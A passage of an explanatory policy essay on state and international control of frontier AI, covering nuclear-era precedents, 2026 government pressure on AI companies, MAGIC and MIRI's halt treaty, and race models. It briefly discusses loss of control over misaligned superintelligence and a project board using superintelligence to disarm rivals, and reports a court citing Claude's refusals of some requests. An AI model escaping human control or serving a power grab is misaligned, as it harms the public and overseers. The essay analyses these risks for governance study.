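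Groves also had the advantage that no atomic bomb companies existed in 1942, so he could create an industry from nothing and write the contracts himself. A government that started an AGI project now would have to deal with companies that already have models, customers and, in several cases, millions of shareholders.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, after a long argument over how much power the armed forces should keep. The Act gave the programme the public legal basis it had lacked during the war. On 1 January 1947 the army handed its plants and laboratories to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members needed the Senate's approval.

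The commission owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and, with small exceptions for research, every plant that could produce it. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for making fissile material or weapons. Information about fissile material and weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government, and it was withheld even from Britain despite wartime agreements. The commission was legally required to keep a joint committee of eighteen members of Congress fully informed, whereas previously seven congressional leaders had been briefed.

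Companies continued to operate the plants under contract. In 1954 Congress allowed private firms to run licensed reactors, and in 1964 it allowed them to own the nuclear fuel, ending an eighteen-year state monopoly on fissile material.

An AI version of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could make the state the owner of all models above some level of capability and let their developers operate them. But the Atomic Energy Commission could enforce its monopoly on fissile material because the material was rare and came from enormous plants. Models are far easier to copy and hide, so a state that wanted the same control would probably have to own or license the large computing clusters too.

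### Steps between regulation and ownership

American law gives the government several ways to direct a company without buying all of it.

| Step | What the government gains | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Conditions on what it buys, and the power to drop a supplier | The company and its other customers |
| Defense Production Act | First place for its orders, a say in where scarce supplies go, information | The company, and payment for the orders |
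| Equity stake | A share of profits, and votes if the stock carries them | Management, unless the stake is very large |
| Golden share | A veto over a list of decisions | The profits, and all decisions not on the list |
| Compulsory licence | Use of an invention without the owner's consent | Payment, and any know-how they have kept secret |
| Nationalisation | The whole company | Compensation |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for since turning it into a general tool of economic intervention. President Biden's administration issued an order that used the act to make AI developers report their safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

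Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a president could also use the Act to make companies accept government contracts and to direct the supply of computing power. If the government's own project took all the necessary chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, although every AI company would still be legally private. She adds that lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

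The US government's deals with Intel and US Steel show that the size of a stake is a poor guide to control. In August 2025 the government converted about $8.9 billion of grants to the chipmaker Intel into roughly 10% of its shares. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. According to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, the stake was worth about $50 billion by June 2026. At US Steel, by contrast, the government received a single golden share in June 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The share pays nothing, but US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad or close certain plants. A golden share in an AI developer could similarly require government consent for releasing weights, choosing where to put data centres and starting training runs above a certain size.

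Compulsory licences would do less, because AI companies protect their best work mainly through secrecy. A federal law lets the government and its contractors use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can only sue for payment. But the right to use a patent doesn't give the government a model's weights.

Full nationalisation would almost certainly require an act of Congress. President Truman seized most US steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress.

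### Pressure on AI companies in 2026

The sharpest conflict began in procurement, where Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. He declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

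The Pentagon also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, according to a Fortune article quoted on the forum SoylentNews. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to military systems and the second implies that the military needs it.

Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that one concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The Pentagon gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter its government model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could offer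 updates. The judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused some requests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

Every developer trains its models and can update them, so this reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier whose product may refuse an order. It gives the Pentagon influence over what models value without owning them. The ruling may not last. The administration asked the full court on 18 November not to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The government has excluded Anthropic as a supplier but has not made it drop its two limits.

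In November officials reportedly discussed using the Act against Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Hegseth and his deputy wondered whether they could use the Act to push the board to reinstate him. The Act gives the government no power to appoint executives, but the government could have used it to force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work. A Pentagon official denied the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. Trump confirmed that he had called into a board meeting to press for Huang's return, and the board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

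Proposals for public shareholdings in AI companies came from both left and right. In June Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take 50% of each of the big AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. Trump said he would look into government stakes, and Dolan cites a report that officials had discussed voluntary share transfers with companies including OpenAI. According to Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), the reported figure for OpenAI is 5%. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Anthropic is staying out.

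A 5% stake would bring the government money but no control. Even a 50% stake might not give it control of Anthropic, because the founders' special share carries about half the votes. The government would have only about a quarter of the total votes, unless Congress also overrode the charter.

Kalash argues that nationalisation has already begun if the word includes equity stakes, dependence on government contracts and security vetoes. That definition is too broad to be useful, because a passive shareholder and an owner have very different powers. The administration's general policy has stayed near the bottom of the table. The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary, and he called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December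 and to aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Objections and replies

#### Most of humanity would have no part in it

Bostrom objects that an American state project would exclude countries with 95.8% of the world's people and 74% of its output. Aschenbrenner would respond with an offer modelled on the nuclear treaties. Other countries, including non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not use superintelligence to attack them. This could spread the gains quite widely, but these countries would have to rely on the promise, without the at least partial voting power that shareholders or treaty members would have.

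#### It would provoke rivals

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing for superintelligence could end in defeat, war or loss of control over the AI. They see little public sign that China is racing, and point out that the US loosening its chip export controls doesn't look like racing either. An American crash programme could persuade China to start its own. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that describing AI as a national security contest helps to create that contest.

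Aschenbrenner would reply that China will launch a formidable effort anyway once it understands what AGI can do. If he is right, an American project would do little to change what China does. The disagreement is therefore mostly about China's intentions, and outsiders have poor evidence about those. But a mistaken decision to wait is easier to correct than a mistaken decision to start. A government that waits can still start a project later, though it would lose some time and might have model weights stolen, whereas it would find it very hard to convince a rival that it had ended a project already under way.

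#### Governments may lack the staff

In early 2025 the Trump administration moved to dismiss federal employees still on probation, who included most of those working on AI, according to Rendall and colleagues. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent. The atomic effort began badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and one of his colleagues thought official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year.

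The usual answer is for the government to hire the people who already build the models, as Groves hired DuPont, but officials would still have to judge what those engineers told them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse each new training run, and an emergency channel for reporting dangerous capabilities. As a precedent, she cites an American intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Fast warnings would help only if the board could attract experts, whom the companies pay far more, and the president accepted its refusals.

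#### The state can simply be a customer

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* observes that no government needed a secret project to develop electricity, even though every tank and missile depends on it. States have also bought steel, explosives and computers from private makers without losing their military advantage. This argument is persuasive if AI spreads gradually through the economy and several suppliers remain similarly capable. It is less persuasive if an intelligence explosion gives one company a large lead, because the government would then depend on a single seller more capable than itself.

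### How a Chinese state project would differ

China's leading AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also companies, but the state needs fewer legal steps to direct them. Communist Party committees operate inside large firms. State investors hold golden shares of about 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. The courts also answer to the party, so no Chinese company could expect to win the kind of injunction that Anthropic won in California. Beijing could probably order the developers to merge and leave their shareholders in place.

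Pooling would also bring China a larger technical gain, because its developers now divide a supply of advanced chips that American export controls have made scarce. Foreign governments might notice the change, since many Chinese companies publish their models' weights and a secret state project would have to end that practice. Aschenbrenner's arguments about theft and resources would apply in China much as they do in the United States, but his argument about accountability would not, because it relies on elections and independent courts.

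## A worldwide body, or a treaty that forbids the project

If one government owns the project, other countries have to rely on that government's promises. A treaty open to nearly every country would give them rights of their own. Such a treaty can either set up the only AI project that anyone may run, or forbid all such projects until governments and experts judge them safe.

Supporters of a single worldwide project think control has to start before a model exists. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that a system may become dangerous during training, so an audit of the finished model could come too late. They want all advanced development in one place, where staff can watch each training run and abort it. Countries now outside the race would also get some influence over this development and a share of the benefits.

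Supporters of a ban reply that a shared project would still build something nobody can control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so an international body would know no better than a company. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The halt would have to cover every country, because they expect the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone.

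### CERN as a model

People who want a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI". Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, under a convention that took effect in 1954. Each member has one vote in the governing council, which decides most questions by simple majority. Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three recent years, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total. The convention forbids work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

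Contributions based on income would suit a worldwide AI body, since poor countries could afford to join. CERN's rule of one vote per country would be much harder to transfer. CERN had 25 members in 2025, so the thirteen that paid least could win an ordinary vote while supplying well under a fifth of the money. In a worldwide body on the same terms, the United States would pay roughly a quarter of the costs and have one vote among nearly 200. CERN's large contributors accept this because, at worst, losing a vote means helping to pay for an experiment they would not have chosen. A government that lost a vote on releasing a model able to plan cyberattacks would risk far more.

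CERN can publish everything it learns because nobody can copy its collider. But an AI project's main asset is a file, and publishing it or the methods behind it would give every government and criminal group the same abilities. A promise to avoid military work would also mean little for a model that can do civilian and military research equally well. And CERN had no companies to displace, because there was no commercial market for particle collisions.

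### MAGIC, the only permitted project

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a shared facility like CERN's, but without its openness. Members of their consortium would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations anywhere else, a limit well below the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Cloud companies, which rent out most of the computing and already track its use, would enforce the ban under national law. Members would later also control the supply of chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

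The facility would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, face prison for leaks and accept limits on similar work after leaving. The proposal names Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. Another option, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, would allow more varied research but be harder to secure.

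Researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that do the same work with provable limits on their behaviour. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable systems; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, and the consortium could give them to every member at almost no extra cost. General systems would come later, along with the much larger question of how to divide their profits.

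*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) presents the consortium as a way to put powerful AI under the world's democratic oversight. Such oversight depends on how many members can see what the project is doing. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, and suggest that many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. The other members would then have given up their own projects in return for a promise from those few, much like the countries "in good standing" in MacAskill's plan.

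The proposal's other difficulty is that safety research can also make AI more capable. A method for getting the same performance from a smaller model could produce a much stronger model if somebody applied it at full scale. The consortium would therefore have to hide some of its best safety work from its members. The proposal deliberately leaves aside whether governments would ever agree to such a consortium.

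### International bodies without a monopoly

Ho and colleagues group their eight functions into four possible bodies, none of which needs a ban on everyone else.

| Body | Main task | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | Little settled science, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, and perhaps check compliance | International aviation and nuclear agencies | Slow standard-setting, and reluctant states |
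| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | CERN and the ITER fusion reactor | Access to companies' best models |

The Collaborative comes closest to a worldwide project. It could offer its models as a reward to countries that accept safety rules, and use the models to repair security flaws in power grids or detect misuse of other systems. However, a model strong enough for that work would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some of the states it was meant to serve. The Safety Project avoids this problem because it does not distribute models, but it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence systems as engineers build them.

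### MIRI's draft agreement to halt development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's team, is a fairly detailed text for a ban, with fifteen articles and precedents for each. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would run the system from day to day. The agreement follows a shorter draft from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

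#### Computing limits

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must report the run beforehand, show inspectors their code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.
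- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10²³.

MacAskill's consortium would start restricting training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. People could keep using those models, partly because many have published weights that no government can recall.

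#### Chips

A limit on training is useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, governments would have to find these clusters, place them in declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them. They would then have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

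The drafters chose 16 based on how long a secret run would take. They assume, fairly optimistically, that 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. At that rate, the chips would reach 10²² operations in just over a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a small hidden cluster could complete a run that needs approval but would be very slow to complete a forbidden one.

New chips would be easier to track, since TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants. Companies would keep ownership of their chips and data centres and could still sell access to existing models. The agreement would thus regulate conduct almost completely without transferring property, although a ban on better models would greatly reduce that property's value.

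#### Inspection

Inspectors at declared sites could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work to check the owner's account of it. They could also require slower connections between chips, because training a model passes much more data between chips than running one does. If the inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

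Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The draft also protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offers them asylum.

#### Research

The ban on research is probably the draft's most unusual part. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen H100s could do that in nine days. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

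Members would therefore restrict work on better general training methods, training spread over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. National agencies would stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. To check that members enforced the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the technical body could have someone track their jobs. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so they think this monitoring is manageable. Their main precedent is the secrecy rules in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

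#### Violators and countries outside

Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could rent monitored computing from members. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, other members could impose sanctions and then move on to sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. An attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, stop once the danger had passed and take no territory. A country that left the agreement would have to surrender its large computing clusters and could still be attacked.

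The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift it once alignment researchers had years of proven success and a globally monitored project existed. The ban could therefore lead to something like MAGIC, which would itself prohibit everyone else from exceeding the same limit of 10²⁴ from the start. The two camps disagree mainly about whether an official project should work on advanced AI in the meantime.

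### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have seriously considered worldwide ownership of a dangerous new technology once before. On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations' new commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, beginning with the uranium mines. It would license and inspect harmless uses, and do its own research so that its inspectors understood what they were inspecting.

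Baruch added swift punishment for violators. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission, referring to the veto the great powers had obtained when the UN was founded. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss control. The Soviet government objected that the American plan would open its economy to foreign owners and inspectors, who would answer to an authority with a pro-American majority. It also refused to give up its veto. Neither government stopped its programme during the talks. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, and Soviet scientists were already working on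 their own.

On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that the plan was meant to limit. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in 1948 and tested its first atomic bomb the following year.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The failure suggests that the order of concessions matters a lot. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. MIRI's draft is more even, because both powers would stop at the same time. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. Beijing might disagree that the draft is more even, because American companies would keep the use of their existing models and a much larger stock of chips, while Chinese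 companies could no longer try to catch up.

The Baruch Plan failed before anyone tried having an international authority run the mines and plants, so its failure doesn't show that such an authority couldn't have run them. Rival powers have also accepted inspectors since then. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons. The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan for its lessons about powerful technologies, concluded that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that this support may be weak and cynical.

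Critics of nuclear analogies emphasise how different the technologies are. In 1946 one government owned every bomb, and no industry yet depended on atomic energy. Hiroshima had shown what the weapon did, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast that many experts doubt. Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy defends more modest uses of it, as a source of warnings and a way to get people to take radical policies seriously.

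A treaty forbidding the project would also have to meet a higher standard than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has a good reputation despite four failures in half a century: India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left it to do the same. MIRI's drafters consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their own standard even one such failure would be unacceptable. The nuclear treaties they cite as precedents are evidence that inspections can work, but not that they can work every time.

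### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report. It resembles Ho and colleagues' Commission on Frontier AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other groups, and the Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI. They can describe risks and compare policies, but have no authority to inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

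Even so, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against, while 117 countries voted in favour. If the United States objects to a panel that can only write reports, it is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors soon.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. The plan covered joint development, help for poorer countries, and coordination of rules and standards, but it gave the organization no power to inspect or forbid anything. The organization could give developing countries access to Chinese models and more influence over technical standards, but it is closer to the Collaborative than to either kind of worldwide treaty.

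### Objections and replies

#### Cheaters could hide

MIRI's drafters think that intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At the speeds they assume, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in 12 days and 10²⁵ in about four months. So the agreement covers clusters much smaller than those that foreign governments could reliably detect.

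They reply that detection would not depend on satellites alone. Police could search sales records, technicians could report hidden sites, and few people have the skills to run a secret project. This is fairly persuasive for private offenders, but weaker when a government is hiding the chips, since its police would then be helping to conceal them.

Allowing people to keep using existing models is another problem. In August 2025 the drafters judged that running these models could not do much to advance superintelligence. That judgment is harder to defend now that Anthropic's core plan, as Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, is to have AI improve AI. If running them could help, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. The drafters warn that such checks might become impossible if governments wait too long.

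#### The great powers will not agree

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today. They expect it to appear if leaders come to believe in the danger, perhaps after a serious accident. In the meantime, they suggest smaller steps that would be useful even without the full agreement. The United States and China could promise not to use AI for first strikes on power grids or banks, then exchange confidential information about their largest systems, and later test inspection methods together.

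But the gradual approach conflicts with the drafters' own sense of urgency. With every year spent building confidence, there are more chips to find and better methods that nobody can unlearn. An accident might speed up the process, but governments could equally respond by hurrying to get ahead of their rivals.

#### No voting rule satisfies everyone

A worldwide body has to keep the great powers in without letting them excuse themselves. The proposals make quite different choices.

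| Arrangement | Who decides | Can a great power block action against itself? |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | All members, one vote each | No |
| Baruch Plan | International authority, with punishment through the UN | No, for punishment |
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, both agreeing | Yes |
| Treaty draft for Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Fifteen states, by majority | No |

In MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection needs the consent of both council members, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had violated the treaty. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters cite as their model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within twelve hours.

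The drafters answer that each power would also watch the other through its own intelligence service and have inspectors at every declared site. A refusal would itself be suspicious. Members may also take protective action before the council reviews it. Between the United States and China, enforcement would therefore rest on the threat of sabotage or bombing, and on a promise not to retaliate if the attack was justified. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after losing a data centre to an air strike.

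At the other extreme, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes a council of fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Eight votes can order an inspection, so the ten elected members could send inspectors into American and Chinese laboratories over the objections of all five permanent members. This is fairer to the rest of the world, but the great powers would have to accept roughly what the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

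A compromise would be to copy the chemical weapons rule, under which inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects, and to require American and Chinese consent only for changes to the limits themselves. The two powers could then be sure that nobody would tighten the limits without them, but could not block an inspection of their own secret sites with a single vote.

#### It would create a dangerous authority

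Monitoring researchers and all large computers would give governments tools they could misuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might then control an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

Their reply is stronger for a ban than for a worldwide project. An agency that only inspects would have a lot of information but no superintelligence of its own, whereas MAGIC would have a legal monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. No outside rival could restrain whoever controlled MAGIC.

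## Whether there should be one project, and who could check it

MAGIC would be a monopoly by design, and other proposals come close to one. MacAskill's consortium would restrict frontier training by everyone else, and Aschenbrenner would pool the American effort. Bostrom is neutral between one company and several because he thinks it depends on what AGI turns out to be like. If AGI is another general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it carries extraordinary risks, such as a misaligned superintelligence, a government might license a single company and ban everyone else from building AGI.

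### The safety argument for a single project

The argument has three premises:

- Rivals close behind make caution costly, since a month spent on safety may lose a developer its lead.
- A project without rivals can afford to pause.
- A pause at the right moment reduces the risk of catastrophe.

#### Rivals make caution costly

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule, chosen for their joint benefit, fixed the share of computing each uses to make models more capable, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1%. They race partly because arriving first improves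 their chances of a commercial prize, and partly because each bears only some of the danger its speed creates.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. Everyone suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so it doesn't affect any player's choice between moving now and waiting.

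However, Gan's common rule leaves all three companies in business, so it supports a shared speed limit at least as much as a merger. One company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

#### A project without rivals can pause

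A merger of Western developers would still leave China's developers outside the project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that pooling the West's computing power could lengthen its lead, giving it more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to try to slow the United States. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to stop the work when a pause mattered most.

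Theft could shrink the lead too. A single project has fewer security systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it is also a more tempting target, and spies would probably try to steal from it earlier. Hadshar and Davidson cannot tell whether a merger would make the race with China better or worse.

They expect less racing among Western companies, but perhaps not much less. Regulation could restrain several companies, and competition sometimes helps safety, for example when companies look for faults in each other's models or publish safety research to appear more responsible.

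#### A pause reduces risk

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe as long as it knows how to handle AI more capable than any it has built. Safety research raises the level of capability it can handle, and restraint keeps it from building beyond that level. Racing leaves AI systems of a given ability less time to help with safety research before stronger ones arrive.

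In Gan's model, a month of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8%, and a year cuts it by about 64%. A pause removes the danger of training new models but not the danger of using existing ones, so a pause without any safety progress would only add to the risk. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months, so a project that paused only at the end of them would already have taken most of the risk.

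### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of teams and their knowledge of each other affect safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

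A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, from the added risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the two are equal, so s = µ/(en), capped at 1. If there are five teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

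The table applies their formulas to µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row here, and so does more information about capabilities. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more means full caution. A leader that sees a rival just behind knows how little caution it can take without losing its lead. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to consider that it might have won safely, so it takes fewer risks.

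However, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak.

Lowering enmity between teams can achieve much of the risk reduction that merging them would. If everyone knows every team's capabilities, halving the enmity among five teams cuts the risk from 67% to 45%, almost as far as merging them into two hostile teams. Bostrom notes that investors could spread their money across all the plausible winners, which would give them less reason to care who wins. However, the risk depends on the enmity of the people who set safety levels. At Alphabet and Meta, a few people hold the controlling stakes, so investors who spread their money would have little say over safety.

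The model is very favourable to a single project. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it chooses complete safety (s = 1) and the risk is zero. This result depends on the assumption that any team willing to go slowly can achieve complete safety, which MIRI's researchers deny. The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power.

#### Secrecy or openness

Gan argues that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' result, but the two concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues let teams learn how strong their rivals are, while Gan has companies share the findings that make their models stronger. Gan concedes that real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign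 rivals would also read what is published.

Inspection could make the race worse if inspectors announced how close each developer was to AGI, but probably not if they reported safety failures to a regulator in confidence.

### The first project as a world government

The case against a single project is that it could gain too much power. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. The project has to decide whom its AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. If an intelligence explosion then turns AGI into superintelligence, the board might control systems that could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board could choose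 to give up this power, but nobody could force it to.

The argument holds only if the intelligence explosion is fast, long and concentrated in one place. It fails if competitors catch up within months, or if the project still depends on outsiders for chips and factories.

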